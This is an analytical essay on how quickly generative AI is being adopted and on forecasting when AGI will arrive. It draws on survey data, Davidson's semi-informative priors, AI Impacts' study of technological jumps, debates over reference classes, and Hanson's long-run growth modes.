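ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users worldwide by December 2024, two years after its release. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimates that 10% of Americans used it weekly after just under two years, and 30% about six months later. At least half of that increase probably came from people who already used AI occasionally, or from differences between data sources. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, the share of American adults using any generative AI rose by only ten percentage points in a year, to 54.6%.

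That figure comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who regularly survey Americans aged 18 to 64. The table takes their results from the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and their data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026). It also includes the share of firms, from the US Census Bureau, and revenue growth, from Benjamin Todd's figures for the leading AI companies, which exclude Google's Gemini.

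| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% (August 2024) | 62% (May 2026) | About 20% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) | About 20% |
| Work hours in which people used it | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) | About 30% |
| Work hours it saved | 1.4% (fourth quarter of 2024) | 2.2% (second quarter of 2026) | About 33% |
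| Firms that use AI | 18% (November 2025) | 22% (July 2026) | About 35% |
| Leading AI companies' revenue (end of 2024 = 100) | 100 | 470 (end of 2025) | 370% |

Measures of AI adoption differ partly because firms vary so much in size. In late 2025, about 18% of American firms used AI, about 41% of workers used it for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it, according to a TechInformed report on a Federal Reserve staff note.

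These figures can all be true at once. For example, an economy might have ten firms of 1,000 workers each and 90 firms of ten workers each. If nine of the large firms and nine of the small ones use AI, 18% of all firms use it, but those 18 firms employ 9,090 of the 10,900 workers, or 83%. If half of their staff use AI, that is 42% of all workers. If those people use it for 15% of their working time, AI assists about 6% of all work hours.

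Managers may also not know what their staff use. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and the European Union. In the EU, 65% of respondents used AI, but only 19% said their organisation had formally adopted it. Aaron Levie, who runs the online storage company Box, remembers the same pattern from the early 2010s, when office workers frustrated with their employers' software signed up for Box themselves.

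Revenue has grown far faster than any count of people or hours. It covers customers worldwide, while the surveys cover only the United States, and it gives more weight to customers who pay more. A software company that runs AI agents all night may bring in more revenue than thousands of people with free accounts, but it adds almost nothing to the number of users or the hours people spend working with AI. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, similarly objects to judging AI's spread by surveys of adults, which leave out companies' automated use and probably miss the heaviest individual users.

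The figure for hours saved has a related weakness, because the survey caps the answers. Bick and colleagues ask people who used AI in the past week how much longer the same work would have taken without it, and the highest answer available is "more than 4 additional hours". Someone whose agents did 30 hours of work therefore gives the same answer as someone who saved five. The figures look plausible for ordinary users. Dividing the hours saved by the hours assisted gives a saving of about 21 minutes per hour of AI use.

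Even with these flaws, the figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that new abilities turn into everyday use slowly. The share of work hours saved rose by about half between late 2024 and mid-2026, while the length of task that AI can complete grew roughly thirtyfold at the pace METR measured. The figures are weaker evidence about how long the delay will last, because even ChatGPT's first users had by then had less than four years to change how they work.

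### The personal computer and the internet

In 1984, the US government began asking workers whether they used a computer for their job. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, copied that survey's wording to compare the two technologies. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, 25% of workers said yes. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, about the same share used generative AI at work.

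The economists concluded that AI had spread through workplaces about as fast as the PC. Younger, better-educated and better-paid workers took up both technologies first.

Generative AI spread much faster than the PC or the internet when use outside work is included. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that nearly 40% of adults had used generative AI after two years, compared with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for the PC after three. A later version of the paper by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) raises the AI figure to 45%.

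The 1984 figure probably overstates how quickly the PC spread. The question was about computers in general, so the figure also includes people who worked at terminals connected to older, larger machines. In this respect, the comparison understates AI's speed relative to the PC's.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the comparison is unfair in the other direction. As *Lab vs. Life* recounts, they point out that buying a PC showed more commitment than trying a chatbot, because PCs were expensive and anyone can try a chatbot for free. They also noted that although 40% of adults used AI in 2024, it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of work hours, by the estimate available to them. (The latest version of the paper gives 1–7%.) They concluded that, depending on the measure, AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC did.

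The 1984 survey can't settle the matter because it didn't record how long people used their computers. But someone whose employer had paid thousands of dollars for a computer probably used it for more than a few minutes a day. In late 2024, only about a third of people who used AI for work spent an hour or more with it on the days they used it.

The blogger oliviahelens thinks AI has more in common with social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread in years instead of decades. Those are good comparisons for how quickly people start using something cheap and convenient, but they are less helpful for predicting productivity, because someone can start using a search engine in an afternoon without their employer changing anything.

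The leading AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than the internet industry's did in the 1990s, although a few companies can grow faster than a whole industry.

### From use to output

People can use AI heavily without producing much more. Software development is a good place to look for this gap between use and output, because AI is especially capable there and developers can put its work straight into their products without having to rebuild a factory first.

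Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding as before. Perhaps the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works, didn't speed up nearly as much. Or developers may have spent the extra effort on improving each release, which a count of releases wouldn't show.

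He and colleagues studied a company that required its staff to use AI. They found that the number of pull requests, which are proposals to change a shared body of code, was about twice the baseline. A mandate removes one common cause of delay, which is waiting for staff to choose to try the tools. But a pull request is only a step towards a product, so doubling the number may not double the amount of useful software.

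A 30% rise in releases is still large, and no national statistics show a comparable rise. Bick and colleagues estimated that the time people saved with AI in late 2024 could raise American productivity by 1.1%. If the gain has grown in proportion to the hours saved, it would have reached about 1.7% by mid-2026, or roughly half a percentage point a year since ChatGPT came out.

AI's estimated contribution to productivity growth would already match steam's peak contribution in Britain, about 0.4 percentage points a year. The two estimates measure slightly different things, and the AI figure relies on people's own reports of the time they save and assumes they use that time to do more work.

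The time workers save with AI probably doesn't all become extra output. Among the public-sector AI users whom Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed, 79% said AI had made them more productive, but only 29% said it had increased what was expected of them at work. If managers expect no more than before, workers may spend some of the saved time on longer breaks or more careful work, which output figures mostly miss.

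### Reasons to expect a shorter delay than electricity's

Critics of the comparison with electricity point to several differences that should make AI quicker to change the economy.

- **It runs on equipment that people already have.** Factory owners had to replace working steam engines and shafts, but an office can start using AI over its existing computers and internet connection. AI does need enormous new data centres, but a few companies build those on behalf of everyone else.
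- **It can do some of its own integration.** AI can write the software that connects it to a company's records, and may be able to plan new ways of working too, which factory managers had to work out for themselves. The essay by oliviahelens claims that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 90% of its own code.
- **It might replace a worker directly.** A company doesn't redesign its offices when it hires someone. If an AI system could read the same documents and answer the same emails as an employee, it could take over a job and leave the rest of the workplace as it was.

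Competition could add to the pressure. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that start-ups or lightly regulated countries might use AI aggressively and drive more cautious rivals out of business, much as Uber grew while ignoring taxi laws.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people need time to change their habits even when the software is easy to install, and that regulation and fear of lawsuits add to the delay where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the medical-records company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

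They also argue that much of the knowledge in an organisation is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. An AI system can't read how a particular office handles a difficult client if only the staff know. Physical work is another obstacle, since a language model can't draw blood or drive a lorry.

The St. Louis Fed's figures give some support to these replies. Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher showed nearly 14,000 workers the most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones they did with AI's help. They call AI use "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI's help by at least half of the people who do them.

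Workers in physical and face-to-face jobs are among the least likely to use AI, with 5.3% of animal caretakers and 10.4% of licensed practical nurses using it. Rules and the consequences of errors also seem to matter. A common measure of how well jobs suit AI predicts that 61% of medical secretaries would use it, but only 16.8% do. They work at screens all day, so the likely obstacle is the sensitive records they handle.

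But these obstacles explain only part of the pattern. Nearly half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, roughly twice as many as such scores predict, probably because their jobs also involve planning and communication. Among people who do similar tasks, some use AI for many more of them than others do. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, so practice seems to matter. If inexperience is the main obstacle, workers should use AI for more of their tasks over the next few years, even if neither the law nor AI itself changes.

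The argument about tacit knowledge also depends on whether AI can learn on the job. New employees lack this knowledge too, but they usually pick it up within months by watching and asking questions. If AI could learn equally well, unwritten knowledge would delay its spread by months instead of decades. Patel thinks it still can't, which makes direct replacement of workers less plausible for now.

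Regulation would remain even if AI learned perfectly, so the objections to the electricity comparison are much stronger for lightly regulated desk work than for hospitals. A single estimate of the delay for the whole economy will fit neither very well. Even oliviahelens, who rejects the comparison, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

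### What to expect by 2028

As a benchmark, if current trends continue to the end of 2028, the share of firms using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau, would reach about 40%. The share of work hours saved would reach about 3.4% if it keeps rising in a straight line, or 4.4% if it keeps growing by the same percentage each year.

If AI is spreading like earlier general-purpose technologies, the figures should be close to these or lower. Most adults would use AI, but hospitals and other cautious organisations would still use it sparingly, and software releases would keep growing much more slowly than coding activity.

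If the critics are right that AI can avoid the slow reorganisation, the share of hours saved should rise well above 5%. Companies that give whole jobs to AI should produce far more per employee than their rivals, and the gap between coding activity and releases should narrow as AI also takes on testing and planning.

Revenue would be the clearest test of the two views. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year in July 2026. If their revenue grew 3.2-fold a year, the slowest recent rate for the leading AI companies, it would reach about $1.7 trillion a year by the end of 2028, or a twelfth of Erdil's estimate of what the world pays remote workers. Customers are unlikely to spend that much on tools they use only occasionally, although some might spend heavily in the hope of later gains. People who expect a delay of decades should therefore expect revenue growth to slow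 sharply before then.

The number of people who use AI will be much less informative, because it could reach 80% of adults on either view. Low figures for 2028 wouldn't show that AGI is far off, since Scott Alexander's median forecast of 2034, for example, is consistent with a fairly ordinary economy in 2028. Surveys of working hours could miss a rapid change if agents did most of the work unattended, so output per employee would be a more reliable measure.

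## What past inventions say about the date of arrival, and how the choice of cases changes the answer

The history of electricity and computers is evidence about what happens once a technology works. Forecasters also use past inventions to estimate when AGI will first exist, because researchers have pursued many ambitious goals and we know how long some of them took. The estimate depends heavily on which inventions the forecaster counts.

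### Each year of research as a trial

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the usual starting date for AI research. Since then, this person has heard only how much effort goes into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson estimates what chance they should give to AGI arriving by a given date. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, for no more than a person would cost.

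He starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for an observer who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far. After N sunrises, the chance that it rises tomorrow is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and every trial so far has failed.

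Laplace's rule gives absurd results when applied to AI. It implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure falls to 83% if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month, even though nothing about AI has changed.

Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a much lower first-year chance, f, based on how often other ambitious research succeeds. A first-year chance of 1/300 has the same effect as 300 imaginary trials, of which one succeeded. After 70 real failures there is one success in 370 trials, so the chance for the next year is 1/370. The chance of failing for 20 more years is:

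369/370 × 370/371 × … × 388/389 = 369/389

Everything in between cancels. The chance of success is what remains, 20/389, or about 5%. In general, after n failed years, the chance of success within the next k years is:

chance = k / (1/f − 1 + n + k)

The table uses 70 failed years, from 1956 to 2026, and looks 20 years ahead.

| First-year chance | Chance of AGI within 20 years, as seen in 1956 | Chance of AGI within 20 years, as seen in 2026 | Median wait from 2026 |
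|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 6% | 5% | 369 years |
| 1/100 | 17% | 11% | 169 years |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 95% | 22% | 71 years |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI should greatly change the mind only of someone who expected quick success, so they are weak evidence that AGI is far off. The evidence stays weak even if we start counting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. Technology advanced so slowly for most of that time that Davidson counts all the years before 1956 as only about 139 trials. If he assumes a 1/300 chance of success in the first year, adding these trials lowers his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.1%.

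The median waits are very long because the formula gives some probability to AGI being extraordinarily difficult, and each failure raises that probability. These medians are of little use as predictions, but they matter when a forecaster combines several reference classes.

### Where the first-year chance comes from

Davidson used four reference classes to choose f.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | Davidson's view of the class |
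|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 on a cautious reading and 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technology that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly informative |
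| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first class, he lists 11 successes of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, his cautious estimate gives AI research only a 25% chance of succeeding in its first century, which implies a 1/300 chance in the first year.

The third class is a check on the method. Researchers are trying to build many world-changing technologies at once. Giving each a generous chance of success implies several such changes per decade, far more than history suggests. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) makes a similar objection to giving AGI a 10% chance within ten years just because we know so little. The same ignorance would justify giving a major nuclear catastrophe, a financial collapse and many other events a 10% chance each. With ten unrelated events at 10% each, the chance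 of at least one is 65%.

The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but Davidson trusts them least because solving one is so unlike building AGI. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. He prefers a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. Raising the first-year chance from 1/300 to 1/100 doubles the chance of AGI in the next 20 years.

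### Counting researchers or computing power

A year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people and computers than a year in the 1960s, so it seems odd to count each as one trial. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total research to date as a trial. He used a percentage because most fields seem to need ever more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate.

By this count, a field that grows faster than usual gets through more trials each year. American research as a whole grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, while AI research, judging by published papers, grew by about 11%. Each year of AI research therefore contains about two and a half ordinary years' worth of trials. Seventy failed years become 175 trials, and the next 20 years become 50:

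50 / (299 + 175 + 50) = 9.5%

The chance almost doubles from 5.1%, even though the failures have multiplied as well. This is because the 299 imaginary failures stay the same, and at first they outnumber the real ones. With Laplace's rule, which has just one imaginary failure, the chance stays at 22%.

Davidson's third method counts each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. He assumed that a dollar would buy 100 times as much computing in 2036 as in 2020, and that spending on the largest training run would rise from about $4.6 million to either $100 million or $100 billion. He also guessed that five doublings of computing power were worth one doubling of research. With a first-year chance of 1/300, this method gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 at the lower level of spending and 13% at the higher, compared with 4% when he counted years.

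The lower assumption now looks too cautious. Under it, computing power grows about 2,200-fold by 2036. If training runs have kept growing three- to fourfold a year, they grew between 700-fold and 4,000-fold in the six years to 2026 alone. Trials are therefore coming faster than he assumed, although all those so far have failed.

A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests counting the people interested in when AGI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them live during the last doubling, so a typical member should expect AGI soon. But people in a growing field could have made the same argument in 1970, and it would have misled them.

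### Davidson's range, and what it leaves out

Davidson combined the three ways of counting, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. It hadn't, so the lower figure now applies.

These figures are much lower than almost any current forecast because they exclude everything people have learned about AI itself. Someone isolated since 1956 wouldn't know, for example, that AI can write software. Davidson meant his result as a starting point for people to revise using such evidence, and he accepts that some of them will consider the evidence far more important than the starting point.

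Suppose someone starts with the 5% chance of AGI by 2046 and then learns what AI could do in 2026. If they think such abilities are ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2046 as in one where it doesn't, their estimate should rise to 35%. If they start at 11%, it should rise to 54%. The tenfold figure is invented, but the example shows that strong evidence can greatly raise a low estimate and that the starting point still affects the result.

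Davidson sets f, the first-trial probability, by choosing the chance of success over several decades, so it makes almost no difference whether a trial lasts a month or a year. One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* therefore went too far in calling the method useless on the grounds that nobody can say what the "first trial" of AGI research was.

A better objection is that the chance of success can't have been highest in the first year. Davidson tested this with models in which AGI needs several separate breakthroughs, which makes early success very unlikely. When he kept the chance for the first century the same, his estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and 6.9% with 100. The models don't assume any particular number of breakthroughs is still missing, so anyone who thinks several are should choose a lower figure.

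### How often technology jumps

Davidson's method treats AGI as something that either exists or doesn't. Researchers can also use history to ask how often a technology suddenly leaps ahead of its trend, since a leap could bring AGI years before anyone extrapolating the trend expected it.

The research group AI Impacts spent several years looking for such leaps. It collected about 90 suggestions, many from acquaintances and from questions posted on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). It also offered $50 to $500 for strong examples, Discover magazine reported. The group then looked for measures with enough historical data and ended up with 38 trends from 21 areas of technology.

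AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump by how many years of progress it equals at the earlier rate. Suppose a machine's output had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new model now reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

The group found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, 39 of which were equal to at least a century. Many were in trends so patchy that a large deviation wasn't very surprising. Only ten events caused a jump of more than a century from a clear earlier trend.

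| Event | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | More than 1,000 years |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 years |
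| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 years |
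| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the average rate of such jumps at about 0.1% per trend per year, which gives a trend about a 2% chance of one in the next 20 years. The true rate for ordinary trends is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Neither of its two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, contained a jump of even ten years' worth of progress.

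This is fairly good evidence against a sudden leap in AI's abilities, but large, clear jumps still accounted for about 14% of all the progress in these trends. The growth rate also changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest known temperature at which a material superconducts had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year, and after the 1987 discovery it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. If AI did leap ahead of its trend, we should therefore expect faster progress afterwards.

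The size of a jump also depends on the curve the researcher draws through the earlier data. The ship *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of a straight-line or exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and on a curve that allows for this, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The *Great Eastern* lost money, and nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years.

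### Steady progress with sudden effects

The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how steady progress can produce a jump. In 1909 ocean liners crossed at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the top speed of the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane. Aeroplanes then became faster every year, but until 1919 none could fly the 1,600 miles or so across the ocean. The first one that could crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, so years of improvement in speed appeared in the Atlantic record all at once.

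AI could have a similar effect on jobs. If an employer can't hand over a job until AI is good at all of it, including checking its own mistakes, AI might improve for years with little effect on the job and take it over soon after the last weakness disappears. Anyone who had followed the range of aeroplanes could have seen the 1919 jump coming. To foresee a jump in automation, forecasters would need to measure the abilities AI still lacks as well as those it is known for.

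Smooth progress can also be fast. *Thoughts on short timelines*, a 2018 essay, compared AGI to technologies that improve gradually under heavy investment, such as the top speed of cars, and concluded that AGI had at most a 1–2% chance of arriving within ten years. It argued that AI had produced nothing comparable to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that beat a world champion in 2016, for more than two years. The ten years end in late 2028, so the forecast could still prove right, but many people would now give a much higher chance. The comparison is a reason to expect no sudden leap, but it doesn't show how steep the trend will be. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the computing power behind leading AI systems was already growing about tenfold a year.

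### Flight and the chain reaction, fusion and flying cars

In public debate, people argue from one or two famous inventions more often than from 38 trends. Those who expect AGI soon often cite powered flight. Wilbur Wright later admitted that in 1901 he told his brother Orville that people would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew in December 1903.

Their other favourite example is the nuclear chain reaction. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". In early 1939, Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10%. He achieved one in Chicago in December 1942.

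Wright and Fermi each knew as much about his problem as anyone alive, so even the best-informed doubts don't rule out quick success, though these cases don't show that AGI resembles either invention. Grace lists several features that may explain the leap in explosive power: nuclear fission was a new source of energy, it was already worth a huge effort by the time physicists understood it, the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material. AI has also attracted huge spending. But people have been trying to build AGI since 1956, whereas chemists discovered fission only four years before Fermi's experiment.

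Sceptics respond with the example of fusion power. In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, but no fusion power station yet sells electricity. In 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

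Fusion is a useful precedent for sceptics because it also had a steep trend. From about 1970 to the late 1990s, the standard measure of performance in magnetic fusion machines doubled roughly every two years. Progress then stalled for decades, largely because the next machine was so expensive. AI progress could stall for the same reason if training costs keep multiplying. But unlike fusion reactors, which earn nothing until they work, unfinished AI products already earn companies large sums.

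Flying cars are a weaker precedent. The engineer Moulton Taylor flew one, the Aerocar, in 1949, and American regulators approved it in 1956, but hardly anyone bought it and he built only about half a dozen. Flying cars are therefore evidence about the gap between an invention and its widespread use, but provide almost no evidence about when AGI will exist.

### Why lists of famous cases mislead

Suppose experts say that 100 proposed inventions won't arrive within ten years, and five of them do. Historians will remember what the experts said about those five and forget the other 95. Someone who collects famous remarks will find that the experts were wrong every time, when they were right 95% of the time. A list of notorious disappointments, such as fusion, has the opposite bias. To learn how often doubted inventions arrive quickly, we need to know about all of them, including the forgotten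 ones.

Lists of completed projects are also biased toward fast ones, because they leave out every project that is still going, and the slowest projects are the most likely to be unfinished. Davidson's 11 successes took a median of 75 years, which would put AGI in 2031 if we counted from 1956, but this median excludes goals that researchers haven't yet reached.

An invention's fame is a poor guide even to how large an advance it was. AI Impacts expected to find that penicillin had caused a jump in progress in treating syphilis, but found none, partly because the previous drug was already effective, though much more unpleasant. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was only 10 to 25 years ahead of the existing trend.

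A fairer test would start with a list made before anyone knew the results. Davidson suggests collecting the technologies that people in 1920 thought would matter most in the twentieth century, and checking how well his method would have predicted their arrival. He had not done this when he published, so we can't tell from his work whether the method's percentages are reliable.

### Does AGI belong to any class?

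Some people think these problems can't be solved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone, accepts the use of reference classes when there are many closely similar cases, but thinks AGI has no such class. He thinks good forecasters often succeed by extending a trend line that has been straight for 20 years, while picking five past events that turned out the same way and arguing that a sixth must too is only an analogy.

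The nuclear case supports him. After the discovery of fission, physicists could work out from the masses of the atoms that each fission would release millions of times more energy than a chemical reaction. They could not have predicted this from the record of earlier explosives, whose power per weight had risen only about fourfold in a thousand years. Understanding the mechanism was far more useful than knowing the base rate. But no one has an equally exact theory of intelligence that would let them calculate what a larger AI system will be able to do.

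Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote the AI Impacts study, objects mainly to the term "outside view". *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists the methods he has heard people call by that name, which include using reference classes, but also extending a trend, deferring to experts, and rejecting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He estimates that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The other methods benefit from the good reputation that reference classes gained in studies of forecasting. He wants people to name the method they are using, and gives Davidson's four classes as an example of genuine reference classes.

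His complaint applies to the dispute over dates. People who extrapolate METR's time horizon and people who cite electrification can both say they are taking the outside view, so the label doesn't help anyone decide between them. Some readers defended the term, replying that it still usefully distinguishes looking for patterns from reasoning about mechanisms. One said that remembering to look for patterns had often improved his predictions.

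The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people disagree about whether AGI will transform society for historical reasons rather than technical ones. They hold different views of how far ahead anyone can predict, for example, and of whether technological progress keeps accelerating. Fisher and Severini's oldest example is the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling. He extended the pattern to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

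Fisher and Severini conclude that historians and others outside computer science should have more say in such forecasts. That seems right for choosing reference classes, since an AI researcher has no special knowledge of how factories adopted electricity. But their claim that the disagreement is philosophical rather than about the technology is too strong. Forecasters such as Patel and Erdil moved their dates earlier during 2026 after seeing what new AI systems could do, and their philosophy of history is unlikely to have changed over that period.

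The best defence of base rates is that forecasting without them has a poor record. The Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, it also ran a randomised trial of a one-hour course that taught people several techniques, including the outside view. The course made forecasts roughly 10% more accurate. That result supports using base rates for questions like the tournament's, which were mostly about world events over the following year and often had many precedents. It is much weaker support for using them to predict when AGI will arrive. We also can't tell how much of the gain came from the outside view rather than the other techniques.

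### Mixing three reference classes

A forecaster who can't decide between reference classes can give each a weight. Kokotajlo is wary of this because people usually pick the weights by intuition, and the result can look more scientific than it is.

Take three classes, starting at the end of 2026:

- **Recent trends in AI**, with a median wait of four years. This figure is invented, but it is close to what people get by extrapolating METR's time horizon.
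- **Notable mathematical conjectures**, with a first-year chance of 1/170. After 70 failed years, the median wait is 239 years.
- **Ambitious technologies**, with a first-year chance of 1/300 and a median wait of 369 years.

Davidson's formula gives the chance of AGI within k years as k / (median wait + k). For simplicity, the example uses the same formula for the AI trend, which gives a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and 75% by the end of 2038. The combined chance is the weighted average of the three chances, and the combined median is the date when that average reaches 50%. Averaging the three medians would give the wrong date.

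| Weight on AI trends | Weight on conjectures | Weight on ambitious technologies | Median date | Chance by end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 2033 | 68% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 2042 | 53% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 2061 | 45% |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 2100 | 37% |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 2208 | 22% |

Two people who differ only in whether they give AI's own trend 60% or 40% of the weight get median arrival dates 58 years apart. Their estimates of the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2046 are much closer, at 53% and 37%. The gap between the medians overstates their disagreement because probability in the older classes is spread thinly over centuries. The chance of arrival by a given year is more useful to a government deciding whether to prepare.

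The choice between the two older classes hardly matters. With half the weight on AI trends, the median arrival date is 2057 if the other half goes entirely to conjectures and 2065 if it goes entirely to ambitious technologies. The date depends most on how far the forecaster trusts the recent trend, and counting past inventions can't settle that.

The weights should also change as time passes, because a class becomes less credible if it implies a high chance of early AGI and AGI doesn't arrive. Suppose someone starts with a weight of 50% on the AI trend and 25% on each of the other two classes, and AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030. That outcome had only a 50% chance under the AI trend but more than a 98% chance under each of the other classes, so the three weights become almost equal. The chance of AGI by 2046 falls from 45% to 26%, and the median arrival year moves from 2061 to 2146.

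## What the agricultural and industrial revolutions imply about speed

Even famous inventions have usually left the economy growing at about the same rate as before. Steam added at most about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth in British output per worker. American income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, even as people adopted electricity, cars and computers. The shifts to farming and to industry had much larger effects. By one estimate, each made the world economy grow more than a hundred times faster.

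Some forecasters therefore compare AI with those two shifts instead of with any single invention. A steam engine or a computer takes over some of what people do, but AI that could do everything people do, including research, would in effect increase the number of workers and inventors. These forecasters think economic growth sped up in the past because the number of inventors grew.

Both revolutions happened very recently in human history. In *Growth Over the Very Long Run*, the economist Charles Jones pictures a million years of that history as a 100-yard football field. Farming begins about a yard from the end, and James Watt's steam engine appears in the last inch.

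### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, tried to measure the two shifts in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998; revised 2000). He used estimates of world output over two million years, mostly from Brad De Long, and looked for a few long periods, or "modes", in which output doubled at a steady pace. Three modes fitted the estimates closely.

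| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140-fold |

No economy came before foraging, so Hanson compared its growth with that of the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size about every 34 million years.

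Hanson then supposed that a fourth mode would bring a speed-up similar to one of these three. Dividing 6.3 years by each speed-up gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even at the slower rate, the economy would grow several million-fold in a year. He admitted that this sounded fantastic, but thought forecasts of the earlier shifts would have sounded just as fantastic at the time.

His method is much less precise about when the next mode would begin. If the industrial mode lasted for as much growth as foraging or farming had, the next mode should have started in 1976 or 1996. Using the growth of animal brains as the comparison gives 2072. A different way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120, and an alternative model with four modes gives dates from 1963 to 2162.

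Hanson also refitted his preferred model using only data up to 1900. The refit gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but had industry becoming dominant in about 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method seemed less reliable for timing than for growth rates.

The predicted growth rates also changed between drafts. In a mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), Hanson expected the next doubling time to be between one month and four years. By December 2000, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days (Hanson, 2000).

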